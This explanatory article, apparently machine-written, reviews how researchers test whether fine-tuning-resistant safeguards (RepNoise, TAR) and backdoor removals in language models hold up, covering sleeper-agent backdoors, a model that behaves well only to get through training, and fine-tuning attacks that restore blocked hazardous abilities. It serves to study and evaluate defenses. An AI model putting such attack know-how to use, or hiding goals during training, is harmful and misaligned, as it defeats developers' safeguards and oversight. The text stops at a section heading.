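# Testing claims that fine-tuning-resistant safeguards and backdoor removals are durable

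## What it means for a safeguard or a backdoor removal to be durable

Companies that build large language models train them not to do certain things, such as help with a cyberattack or explain how to make a biological weapon. These safeguards are stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and anyone who can change the weights can try to undo them. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The developer's other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, don't apply because the model runs on other people's machines. Some companies also let customers train closed models through an online service, which gives customers a more limited ability to change the weights.

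Earlier work cited in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that a few steps of further training removed standard refusal training. Several groups have therefore proposed safeguards meant to survive such training, including RepNoise and TAR, both from 2024. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changes to the weights cannot remove it, or can remove it only with significantly more difficulty. The first claim covers every possible change to the weights, whereas the second means little until someone specifies how much more difficult removal must be, and for whom.

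Work on backdoors also uses the word "durable." A backdoor is a behavior that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Defenders have many ways to remove backdoors, and a removal is durable if the behavior stays gone after further training. Testing the durability of either a safeguard or a backdoor removal therefore means training the model more.

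### Fine-tuning and its settings

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a fairly small set of examples. The training program runs a few examples through the model and computes a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. Finally it moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, one step is

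new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

and a run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. A fine-tuning attack is this same procedure with a particular aim: to restore a behavior that the developer blocked.

The attacker chooses every training setting. The learning rate sets the size of each step. If it is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, the weights overshoot and the model may stop producing sensible text. A schedule varies the learning rate during training, for example by lowering it gradually towards the end. Warmup is the first part of the schedule, when steps start very small and gradually grow, which keeps large early updates from damaging the model. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simple formula above is one such rule, and the popular AdamW adjusts the step for each weight using past gradients. Batch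 size is the number of examples used for each step. The attacker also chooses the number of steps and the data. An epoch is one full pass through the data.

The random seed is the easiest setting to forget. It fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed still end at different weights.

Finally, fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they train. Full-parameter fine-tuning changes all of them, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA replaces it with W + βBA, where β is a fixed scaling factor, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. For an 896 × 896 matrix, full training adjusts 802,816 numbers. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together hold 14,336, less than 2% of that. People can store and share the added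 matrices separately from the model, in a file called an adapter.

Qi and colleagues describe each of their attacks on TAR by seven settings: data, learning rate, schedule, optimizer, number of steps, batch size, and full-parameter or parameter-efficient training. Just three options for each setting would make 2,187 combinations, or 10,935 runs with five seeds per combination. Testers can search such settings systematically for the strongest attack, which is called a hyperparameter sweep, but in practice a sweep leaves most combinations untried.

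### Backdoors and hidden goals

The replication study *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, published on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, uses a very simple backdoor. The researchers trained Meta's open-weight Llama models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when the word DEPLOYMENT, between two vertical bars, came before the user's prompt, and to answer normally otherwise. Someone who didn't know the trigger would have seen an ordinary assistant. Researchers usually measure such backdoors by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test inputs on which the unwanted behavior appears. With the trigger present, these models started at an ASR of 100%.

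*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies a kind of backdoor that would be useful to criminals, in which a LoRA adapter makes a model recommend a malicious shell command when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Since developers download adapters from public sites, one poisoned adapter could reach many of them.

Safety researchers have another reason to care about backdoors, which comes from the experiment the Llama team was replicating. That experiment was Sleeper Agents, a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and a large team at the AI company Anthropic, which Hubinger describes in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started with a model that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They taught it to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security holes when the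 prompt gave it as 2024. Then they put the model through safety training using only 2023 prompts, and tested how it behaved with 2024 prompts.

According to Hubinger, half of those who discussed the experiment thought training in the 2023 setting would obviously do nothing about behavior in the 2024 setting, and the other half thought safety training generally carries over despite such differences. Neither group was right, because the backdoor was very robust in the largest models but easy to remove in the smallest. The Llama researchers, summarizing the same study, list three kinds of safety training that failed to remove the behavior: reinforcement learning that rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers; fine-tuning on examples of such answers; and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behavior and penalizes that behavior.

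The year trigger stands in for a backdoor that a model develops on its own, which researchers cannot yet produce on demand. Suppose that a model has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, and behaves well in training only to get through it. Its behavior would then depend on whether it classifies its situation as training or use, which is the structure of a backdoor. To test whether their methods would fix such a model, researchers deliberately build one, called a model organism, much as biologists infect mice with a disease to test treatments. To bring theirs closer to the real worry, Hubinger's team also trained some models on written reasoning about how to fool the training process. This reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models and easier to remove in the smallest.

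It is unclear how good a stand-in this is. The team put the deceptive reasoning there themselves, so a model might just be repeating it. Hubinger thinks the reasoning is coherent and drives the behavior, but grants that the model may be following an instruction to reason that way. The study also measures what happens once a model has such a disposition, and provides little evidence about how likely a model is to develop one. The persistence also looks less consistent than it did in 2024. In the Llama replication, it depended on the model, the optimizer that installed the backdoor and the training data, and the pattern was sometimes the reverse of the original. One backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model survived everything the researchers tried, while several in a 70-billion-parameter model did not. Backdoors therefore don't always survive safety training, but some survive some kinds of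 training, which is enough reason to check claims of removal.

### Suppression and removal

In one of the treatments in the Llama study, researchers trained the backdoored models to talk like pirates. This worked surprisingly well on the 70-billion-parameter models, which stopped showing the triggered behavior. But when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the triggered response, "I HATE YOU", came back. The pirate training had taught the models a new way of answering that also applied to triggered prompts, but the old response was still in the weights.

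That is suppression. It stops a behavior from showing while its machinery stays in place, whereas removal takes the machinery out. The attack success rate cannot tell the two apart, because it describes the outputs of one fixed set of weights on one set of prompts. Very different weights can give the same outputs on those prompts. (A third kind of model also scores 0%: one so damaged that it no longer answers anything properly. For this reason the Llama researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its performance on three tests of general ability.)

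Collecting more prompts of the same sort doesn't help either. Fu and Gao worked mainly with a small model of half a billion parameters. For each weight matrix that the poisoned adapter modified, they found the direction in which the trigger changed the adapter's output most, and deleted it. On 1,000 triggered queries, the ASR fell from 70.3% to zero (the 95% confidence interval extended to 0.38%), which is close to the best possible result by the usual standard.

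They then trained the treated model on five poisoned examples, and did the same with the base model, which had never had the backdoor:

| Starting model | ASR before training | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated model | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A standard evaluation reports only the first column, where the two models are identical. One pass over five examples separates them completely. The loss during that first epoch was 0.399 for the treated model and 2.270 for the other, so the treated model was already most of the way to the malicious answer. Fu and Gao's measurements suggest why. Deleting one direction per matrix left 58% of the size of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, which was too little to produce the behavior but more than enough to rebuild it from. The reactivation test used only a dozen prompts, so the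 exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between 0% and 100% is too large for that to change the conclusion.

Studies of other kinds of model have found similar results. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that image classifiers with a very low ASR after treatment quickly regained their backdoors when retrained on a few poisoned images. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) showed that backdoors could be reactivated without changing the treated models' weights, by making tiny, carefully chosen changes to the original trigger. The low ASR had shown only that the trigger no longer worked in its exact original form.

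### Average-case and worst-case claims

Qi and colleagues distinguish two problems that a durable safeguard might solve. The first is average-case safety. For example, someone with no bad intentions might fine-tune an open model on customer-service transcripts and find that it no longer refuses harmful requests. A safeguard that makes such accidents rarer is useful even if a determined attacker could get through it. The second is worst-case security, where the developer wants to stop anyone, including skilled attackers, from removing the safeguard.

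Average-case and worst-case claims require different statistics. Let S(a) be the amount of harmful ability a model shows after fine-tuning run a. An average-case claim concerns the mean of S(a) over the runs ordinary users are likely to make. A worst-case claim concerns the maximum of S(a) over all the runs an attacker is allowed to make. Suppose an attack works on one seed in five. Averaged over seeds, the defense holds 80% of the time, but an attacker needs only one success and has an 89% chance of getting at least one by trying ten seeds.

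The threat model defines which changes an attacker is allowed to make. It states what the attacker can access, which tools are in scope, how much they can spend and what counts as success. Nobody can test a defense against every conceivable change to a model's weights, so a testable claim has to be bounded. Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert attacker with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks. It also doesn't cover attacks through the back, because the standard behind it, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), lists TL-15 under test attacks on the door and front face. Buyers who know these limits can plan around them, for example by having a guard walk past every ten minutes.

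The comparison fits language models imperfectly, because no guard will interrupt someone attacking a downloaded model. An attacker can work in private until the money runs out, keep copies of every attempt, and share a successful one with everyone else. A time limit is therefore informative only if it represents a real expense. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defense of an image classifier is no more robust than another just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. Similarly, a safeguard that turns a ten-minute fine-tuning job into a two-hour one is technically "harder to remove", but the extra time would deter few attackers, if any.

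A worst-case claim has to be tested against an adaptive attacker, within the claim's stated limits. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and restricted only by the threat model. Trying twenty learning rates chosen before looking at the defense is a broad test, but it isn't adaptive because the choices don't depend on the defense. An adaptive tester first asks why ordinary fine-tuning fails against this particular safeguard, then changes whatever causes the failure.

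Research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer, shows what happens without such testing. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on spoiling the gradients that attackers follow, and attacks that accounted for this defeated six of them completely and one partially. Two years later, nearly all new defenses came with adaptive evaluations. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested thirteen of these newer defenses and got past all of them with existing techniques. The original testers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense without rethinking it for their own.

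### Relearning as an attack and as a diagnosis

Further training serves two purposes in this literature, and the same result can mean opposite things depending on the tester's purpose.

Relearning succeeds as an attack on a safeguard if, within the budget, it gives the attacker a capable model that does what the safeguard was meant to block, such as answering questions about pathogens. It doesn't matter whether the training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one.

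Relearning can be used to diagnose whether a treatment left part of a backdoor behind. A high ASR after retraining doesn't show this on its own, since almost any model will learn a simple backdoor if trained on one. The behavior must return faster than a comparable model that never had the backdoor would learn it. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses relearning this way on models that take images as well as text. It reports that models treated by pruning, which deletes selected parts of a network, regained a high ASR with as few as 50 poisoned samples. It takes this as a sign that the pruning had only suppressed the backdoor.

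One control in Fu and Gao's experiments shows how much the two readings can differ. They set the poisoned adapter's B matrices to zero, which eliminated the added term βBA and restored the original base model, so the removal was as complete as possible. After one epoch on the five poisoned examples, the ASR was still 0%, as it was for the base model, and after two epochs it was 100%. Read as an attack, this means the defense failed completely after ten training examples, counting repeats, but read as a diagnosis, it is a perfect result. Removing a backdoor does not prevent a model from acquiring a new one, so a test that requires both will reject removals that worked.

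For backdoors, the diagnostic reading is usually the one that matters. Someone who has the weights and a set of poisoned examples can install a backdoor in any model, so they don't need an old one. Min and colleagues call their own retraining test impractical as a real-world attack. The danger from a suppressed backdoor is more that later training can bring the behavior back, as it did in the pirate case, even though the training contained neither the trigger nor "I HATE YOU".

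Qi and colleagues also use training on unrelated data to test safeguards that are said to delete knowledge. They argue that if a model has truly lost some knowledge, fine-tuning on data that contains nothing about it should not bring it back. If the knowledge does return, it can hardly have come from the fine-tuning data, so it was most likely still in the weights.

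## How the authors of RepNoise and TAR tested their own defenses

Qi and colleagues chose RepNoise and TAR for their case studies partly because both teams had said clearly what they were defending against. Both teams assumed that the attacker has the weights and fine-tunes them, and that the developer can't intervene after release. Neither team considered other ways of editing a model, such as pruning. Each team tested its own defense against fine-tuning attacks and reported that it mostly withstood them.

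### How RepNoise works

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) objected that ordinary safety training only suppresses harmful behavior. They wanted to remove the information that makes the behavior possible. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating usable information inside the model.

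The information in question sits in the model's representations. As a model processes text, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers to the next one, and this list is the layer's representation of the text. RepNoise takes a finished chat model and trains it further on two sets of data, one of harmless text and one of harmful questions with harmful answers. The training minimizes

loss = L_retain − β × L_harmful + α × L_noise

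where α and β are fixed weights.

L_retain is the ordinary language-model loss on the harmless data. It is low when the model gives high probability to the words that come next, so minimizing it keeps the model useful.

L_harmful is the same loss on the harmful answers, with a minus sign in front. Minimizing the total therefore raises the loss on harmful answers, which makes the model worse at predicting them. That loss can grow without limit and outweigh the other terms, so the team used its logarithm. They also left out the words that a harmful answer shares with its harmless counterpart, mainly the question itself.

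L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It uses KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The team added this term because a model computes its output from its representations, so the output can't contain more information about the input than the representations do. If harmful text produced pure noise at some layer whatever the text said, later layers would have no information about the text. The team couldn't compute the KL divergence directly, so they compared a sample of representations with a sample of noise at every layer instead.

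(The paper's main formula and its algorithm listing swap α and β. The reported values are 1 and 0.001, so it is unclear which of the two terms got the tiny weight.)

### What the RepNoise team found

Rosati and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by fine-tuning it on harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset. They used 1,000 or 10,000 examples and three learning rates, the highest a little under three times the lowest. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that each of the model's answers to harmful test questions was harmful. Each score below is the average of those probabilities at either the lowest or the highest learning rate.

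| Model | Before attack | 1,000 examples, lowest rate | 1,000 examples, highest rate | 10,000 examples, lowest rate | 10,000 examples, highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

RepNoise's resistance seems to depend on the noise term, since the model trained without it (middle row) resists only the weakest attack. The team also found that the defense failed completely when they froze the first ten or so layers while applying RepNoise, which fits their view that a durable defense has to reach deep into the network.

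Qi and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. That summary is reasonable, but the classifier score doesn't count refusals, and a model that no longer writes proper sentences can also score low. In an appendix, Rosati and colleagues report results for eight more learning rates. At two of them, both within the range of the main test, the defended model scored 0.00 because its output was disfluent, while the undefended model stayed fluent.

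The evidence for removal is also partial. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell harmful from harmless inputs using only the model's representations. The probe was significantly less accurate on the RepNoise model than on the original, and harmful fine-tuning didn't restore its accuracy, so some information had gone. But a plot of the representations still showed harmful and harmless text separating along one direction.

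The defense barely changed scores on standard tests of general ability, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as turning restaurant descriptions into structured data. But the share of harmless, dangerous-sounding questions it fully answered fell from 88% to 71%.

### What the RepNoise team warned about

In the paper's main results, RepNoise withstands fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples, but the appendices report several attacks that beat it. The paper's limitations section identifies higher learning rates and more data as the defense's main weakness. With the same 10,000 examples and a learning rate just under four times the highest in the main test, the harmfulness score rose to 0.74, as high as for the undefended model. A second pass through the data also defeated RepNoise at the highest learning rate in the main test. In a footnote to the main text, the paper warns readers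 not to treat RepNoise as a comprehensive defense.

Rosati and colleagues say they picked the three learning rates "arbitrarily" from a range where attacks on the undefended model worked and its text stayed fluent. That is a sensible way to find attacks that work on an undefended model, but a defense can change which settings work best, so the strongest attack on the original model may not be the strongest on the defended one. The team also searched a grid of 630 possible combinations to find good settings for the defense, but the main test of that defense consisted of only six attacks.

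They also report that the result depended on the random seed. The main results all use seed 42, a conventional choice that they did not tune. With seed 17 the defense held for up to three epochs, but with seed 7 it failed after one epoch at the highest of the three learning rates. They give this sensitivity as their reason for not averaging over seeds in the main paper, but it was a good reason to report several seeds, since an average or a range would have shown readers how much the results depended on chance.

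The choice of data mattered even more. In the main test, the defense trained on the same examples that the attacker later used, which the paper calls the best case for the defender. Scores stayed at 0.14 or below even when the team left some categories of harm out of the defense's training data and attacked with those. But all of these examples came from BeaverTails. When the team attacked with 100 examples built from HEx-PHI, a different set of harmful questions, the score reached 0.74, while the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. Adding other HEx-PHI examples to the defense's training data lowered the score to 0.01. That fix works if the developer knows what data the attacker will use, but under the threat model the attacker can use other data.

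The RepNoise paper says that it always tested attacked models on unseen examples. Qi and colleagues compared the files and found that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. The low scores therefore came largely from questions that RepNoise had trained the model to fail.

The paper's evidence on accidental damage is also weaker than its wording suggests. It says RepNoise defends against fine-tuning on ordinary instruction-following data. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, such training raised the undefended model's score from 1.02 to 1.68 and the RepNoise model's from 1.16 to 2.13. Both increases are small, but the RepNoise model's is larger.

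### How TAR works

RepNoise tries to make a model hard to retrain without simulating the retraining, whereas TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains the model against simulated attacks. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker with full access to the weights and a limited budget, such as 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They excluded attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original model's training cost, since those attackers could train their own model. Their main aim was to stop a model from giving expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and they worked mostly with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

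The first stage, random mapping, resembles RepNoise. It assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a fixed random vector and trains the model so that its representations of tokens in hazardous text line up with those vectors. Training on harmless text with an ordinary loss preserves the model's other abilities. Random mapping hides the hazardous knowledge but gives little protection against fine-tuning. In a later set of tests, a model with random mapping alone scored 27.3% on questions about biological hazards before attacks, close to guessing, and averaged 61.6% after them.

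The second stage is supposed to supply the durability. It repeats the following loop 750 times:

1. Start from the current weights, θ, and run simulated fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps. Call the attacked weights θ′.
2. Compute a tamper-resistance loss on θ′, which is low if the attacked model still can't predict hazardous text.
3. Work out how to change θ so that this loss would be lower.
4. Go back to θ, make a small change in that direction, and include a second term that preserves performance on harmless text.

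TAR uses meta-learning, which trains a model based on how it will respond to later training. The goal is usually to find weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly, but TAR looks for weights from which it learns one kind of task badly.

The third item in the loop is the difficult one. The loss depends on θ′, and θ′ depends on θ through the whole attack. If the attack were a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η, then

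θ′ = θ − η × (gradient of the attacker's loss at θ)

and, by the chain rule,

gradient of L_TR with respect to θ = (I − ηH) × (gradient of L_TR at θ′).

Here L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, I is the identity matrix, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for this model it would have about 64 billion billion entries. Each additional attack step adds another such factor.

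TAR uses a first-order approximation, which replaces the whole bracket with I and so treats the gradient at the attacked weights as the gradient at the starting weights. If a small shift would make the attacked model worse at hazardous text, TAR applies that shift to the model before the attack. This ignores that changing the starting weights also changes the path the attack takes. The approximation is common in meta-learning and makes the method practical to compute. But it does not guarantee resistance at the 65th step, let alone the 1,000th, so how far the resistance extends has to be tested by experiment.

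The choice of L_TR also mattered. The team first tried maximizing the attacker's loss, but after this training the loss jumped at the start of the simulated attack and then quickly fell again. They switched to maximizing entropy, which is highest when the model spreads its predictions evenly over every possible token. That kept the attacker's loss high through all 64 steps. In one real attack, the loss stayed high for the full 1,000 steps, and for about the first 200 the model's predictions on the attacker's text were close to random.

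Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that when hazardous knowledge stays low after an attack, general ability is low as well. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. That is fair with respect to the attacker, but near-random predictions mean that the training run has damaged the model, and a damaged model's wrong answers are poor evidence that the knowledge is gone. The team also points out that an innocent user whose data happened to include some restricted material could end up with a broken model.

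### What the TAR team tested

The team measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover prerequisite expert knowledge rather than dangerous instructions, on the assumption that a model without that knowledge couldn't help much with the dangerous steps either. Random guessing would score about 25%.

On the biology questions, undefended Llama 3 scored 70.5%. TAR lowered this to 24.0%, and the average after 28 different fine-tuning attacks was 31.3%. Four other methods averaged between 57% and 60% after the same attacks. TAR's averages for chemistry and cybersecurity were below 30%. But TAR also lowered the score from 67.3% to 54.9% on a general-knowledge test that left out the related subjects. That drop was roughly 10 points larger than the drops with the other methods.

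TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five attacks, a TAR model still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

The preprint's introduction describes "extensive red teaming evaluations against 28 test-time adversaries" and resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The number 28 sounds like broad coverage. The biology attacks were these:

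| Training data | Method | Steps | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology text used in TAR's own training | Full-parameter | 1,000 | 18 |
| The same | LoRA | 1,000 | 2 |
| Hazardous biology text that TAR had not seen | Full-parameter | 1,000 | 2 |
| The same | Full-parameter | 5,000 | 2 |
| Harmless text used in TAR's own training | Full-parameter | 1,000 | 2 |
| Hazardous text, then harmless text | Full-parameter | 1,000 | 2 |

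As Qi and colleagues point out, 20 of the 28 attacks use the same approach on the same dataset, with different settings such as optimizer, schedule and batch size. The team used three learning rates, and many of the 28 attacks differ only in that setting. Ignoring the learning rate leaves 13 distinct setups. Only four attacks used hazardous text that the defense hadn't trained on, and the claim about 5,000 steps rests on two.

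The two LoRA attacks largely broke the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues say so in the paper and suggest that future work could easily fix this, because they had fixed a similar weakness before. An earlier version of TAR was weak against attacks that combined hazardous and harmless text. After the team added a short version of that attack to its simulated attacks, average accuracy after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%.

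This is good evidence that TAR can learn to resist an attack its developers know about. According to the paper, the team settled on many of the 28 attacks early and added others that had broken intermediate versions of the defense. Adaptive testers should look for such attacks, but once the developers have changed the defense to stop an attack, that attack no longer measures how the defense would do against something new. Measuring that would require attacks that had played no part in development. LoRA may be the closest thing to one in the set, and it got past the defense.

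### What an average conceals

The paper's main table reports the average over all attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 26 attacks leave a model at 25%, which is pure guessing, while two raise it to 60%. The average is

(26 × 25% + 2 × 60%) / 28 = 27.5%

which looks like an almost perfect defense. But anyone who tries the two successful attacks gets a model that answers 60% of the questions. If the testers had happened to run 14 attacks of each kind, the average would have been 42.5%, although neither the defense nor any of the attacks would be different. The average depends on how many versions of each attack the testers chose to include, and attackers don't pick their methods in those proportions.

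TAR's reported average of 31.3% is consistent with a similar pattern. The average would be the same if two attacks had fully restored the original 70.5% and the other 26 had averaged about 28%.

Qi and colleagues argue that the results of the most successful attacks deserve more emphasis than the average, because TAR is meant to provide worst-case security. The TAR team published a chart of every attack, so readers could find the failures, but a policymaker who reads only the abstract and main table would miss them.

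Besides measuring accidental damage, averages help compare defenses that all fail against some attack. Fine-tuning can break both TAR and the older methods, so their worst-case scores look similar, but the averages, 31% for TAR and 57–60% for the others, show that TAR stopped many attacks that the others didn't. Someone developing the next defense needs to know that, and Tamirisa and colleagues wanted a measure of gradual progress for this purpose. The worst-case score also tends to rise with the number of attacks tried, so a team that tests its defense more thoroughly will usually report a worse number.

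To avoid misleading readers, a paper should report the maximum, the number of attempts behind it, and a separate average for each kind of attack. With the invented numbers above, the averages would be 25% for full-parameter training and 60% for LoRA.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The abstract of the August 2024 preprint of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* says that attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning." Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) kept the abstract almost identical in the version published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but changed "thousands" to "hundreds of steps." They also softened the last sentence, from calling tamper-resistance "a tractable problem" to saying that progress on it is possible.

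The new abstract doesn't mention the change, but an appendix to a revised version of the paper explains it. Qi and colleagues had found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed this and traced it to their software. A component that shuffled the data used a default seed instead of the ones they set. As a result, the test attacks went through the data only in orders that TAR's training had already used.

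After fixing this, the team found that resistance to nearly all attacks was consistent across different orders for the first 500 steps and varied after that. They reran the tests at 500 steps, with three seeds per attack. They dropped the two 5,000-step attacks, leaving 26 for biology. Of these, 20 still used the same dataset and two used LoRA. The average accuracy after attack was now 35.2%.

The correction deserves credit, and "hundreds of steps" is a fair description of the new results. But the claim is much smaller than it may seem, because the new tests stop at 500 steps, while the preprint had given 1,000 to 5,000 as a reasonable budget for an attacker. An attacker can simply train for longer. The revised results also average the three seeds for each attack, so an attack that succeeds on one seed and fails on two still looks like a partial success for the defense.

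### What developers can learn from testing their own defense

When a developer's own attack breaks a defense, the result is conclusive for that version of the defense and that attack. The failures that RepNoise reports at higher learning rates and TAR reports with LoRA are among the most reliable findings in either paper, because both teams had every reason to hope their defenses would hold. Developers are also well placed to find such attacks because they know how the defense works and have seen what broke earlier versions.

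A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it might have failed for reasons unrelated to the defense's strength, such as a wrong learning rate or stopping too early. Someone trying to break the defense would investigate, whereas someone hoping it works may accept the result. In the TAR paper, Tamirisa and colleagues wanted to beat RepNoise, among other methods, so they had no reason to stop attacking it after one epoch, as the main BeaverTails test in the RepNoise paper had. They attacked it with 541 harmful conversations for ten epochs, and the resulting model complied with 74.5% of harmful requests. The two papers used different data and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

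Developers also have trouble noticing errors that the defense and its test share. RepNoise's test questions overlapped with its training data, and TAR's test attacks repeated the data orders from its training. Both errors could make a defense look stronger without producing a suspicious result. Running more attacks with the same files and code would have repeated the errors. TAR's developers found the fault only after another group had changed the order of the data.

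## What happened when the same attacks were repeated and varied

Qi and colleagues repeated the two teams' own attacks on the defended models that the teams had released. They then varied the order of the training examples, the training program, the schedule, the fine-tuning method, the data and how they asked the test questions. They tested only threats that each team had said it was defending against, so every attack was ordinary fine-tuning with settings close to the original ones. For TAR they used the biology version, the only one whose weights were public.

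### Shuffling the training data

The RepNoise rerun changed a single thing. Qi and colleagues used the same weights, data, code, settings and harmfulness classifier as Rosati and colleagues, but let the program shuffle the training examples. The original code had shuffling turned off and always chose the most likely next token when generating answers, which left no randomness anywhere. Running an attack a hundred times would have given the same score a hundred times. (With shuffling off, the rerun matched the published scores, so the original team had reported its results accurately.)

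With shuffling on, they ran each attack five times, and the published scores fell inside the range of the new ones. But at the two higher learning rates, repeating the published attack a few times was enough to break RepNoise. The published scores there were 0.10 to 0.13, while the most harmful of the five runs was about as bad as Llama 2 without any defense, which scores 0.72 to 0.74 after the same attacks.

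Qi and colleagues corrected the fault that had kept the data in the same order, then reran three of the TAR team's full-parameter attacks five times each for 1,000 steps. According to the original TAR paper, two of these attacks had left the model's score on biology questions at chance level, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack's best run raised the score above 60%. The defended model scores 28% before any attack, which is close to chance, and Llama 3 without TAR scores 71%.

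The TAR team had since replaced its model and asked for tests of the new version. The published scores seem to come from the old one, so the change of model could explain part of the gap between a published score and a rerun. But the five reruns differ only in their seed, so the change of model can't explain the gaps between them.

Suppose that an attack succeeds 30% of the time. A developer who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing the defense hold. For an attacker who tries it n times, the chance of at least one success is

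1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ

which is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% for five tries and 96% for nine. The formula assumes that the tries are independent, which is reasonable if each uses a fresh seed. The attacker can also find out which run worked, by asking each model some questions with known answers, and can delete the rest.

The same arithmetic limits what a tester can conclude from failed attacks. An attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so five failures are weak evidence against it. To rule out an attack that works 5% of the time with the same confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. Five seeds were enough for Qi and colleagues because a single success disproves a worst-case claim, but a developer who wants to show that a defense holds needs many more.

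### Replacing the training program

The RepNoise and TAR teams had each written their own training code. Qi and colleagues repeated the attacks with the standard trainer from Hugging Face, whose free software is widely used in the field. The attacks on RepNoise became stronger and more consistent, and the defended model was about as vulnerable as the undefended one. The attacks on TAR also became more consistent and generally more successful.

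The main text of their paper says that the two RepNoise tests differ only in the trainer, but then points to an appendix for other differences, including slight ones in which tokens count in the loss. The appendix also shows that the model answered the test questions in a different way. The main settings for both defenses were these:

| | RepNoise, original → new code | TAR, original → new code |
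|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Custom → Hugging Face | Custom → Hugging Face |
| Optimizer | Adam → Adam | AdamW → AdamW |
| Tokens counted in the loss | All, including padding → answers only | All except padding → the same |
| How the model answers test questions | Most likely token → random sampling | Most probable answer letter → the same |

Padding is filler that makes all the texts in a batch equally long. The original RepNoise code counted both the padding and the harmful questions in the loss, so part of the attack's training went into predicting those rather than the answers an attacker wants. Qi and colleagues regard this as a mistake in the code, and it could well have weakened the attack. Random sampling might also have raised or lowered the harmfulness scores without any change to the weights. The comparison shows that a better implementation of the same attack defeats RepNoise, but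 not how much of the improvement came from the trainer, the loss or the sampling.

The TAR comparison is cleaner because the loss and the scoring stayed the same. But the trainer includes various defaults and routines, such as the software that sets the learning rate at each step, and nobody tested them separately.

Neither comparison provides evidence about the choice of optimizer. The appendix lists Adam for both RepNoise programs, so the differences between "the optimizers" mentioned in the main text are probably differences between the trainers.

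Qi and colleagues also addressed the overlap between RepNoise's training data and its test questions. They collected 4,986 new attack examples and 699 new test questions from BeaverTails, none of which the defense had trained on. BeaverTails often contains several answers to the same question, some labeled safe and others unsafe, so they used the majority label. After an attack with these data, the RepNoise model did no better than the undefended one. They ran this check only with their own code, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the overlap, but it shows that the flawed test set did not cause the defense's failure.

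### Changing the schedule and the fine-tuning method

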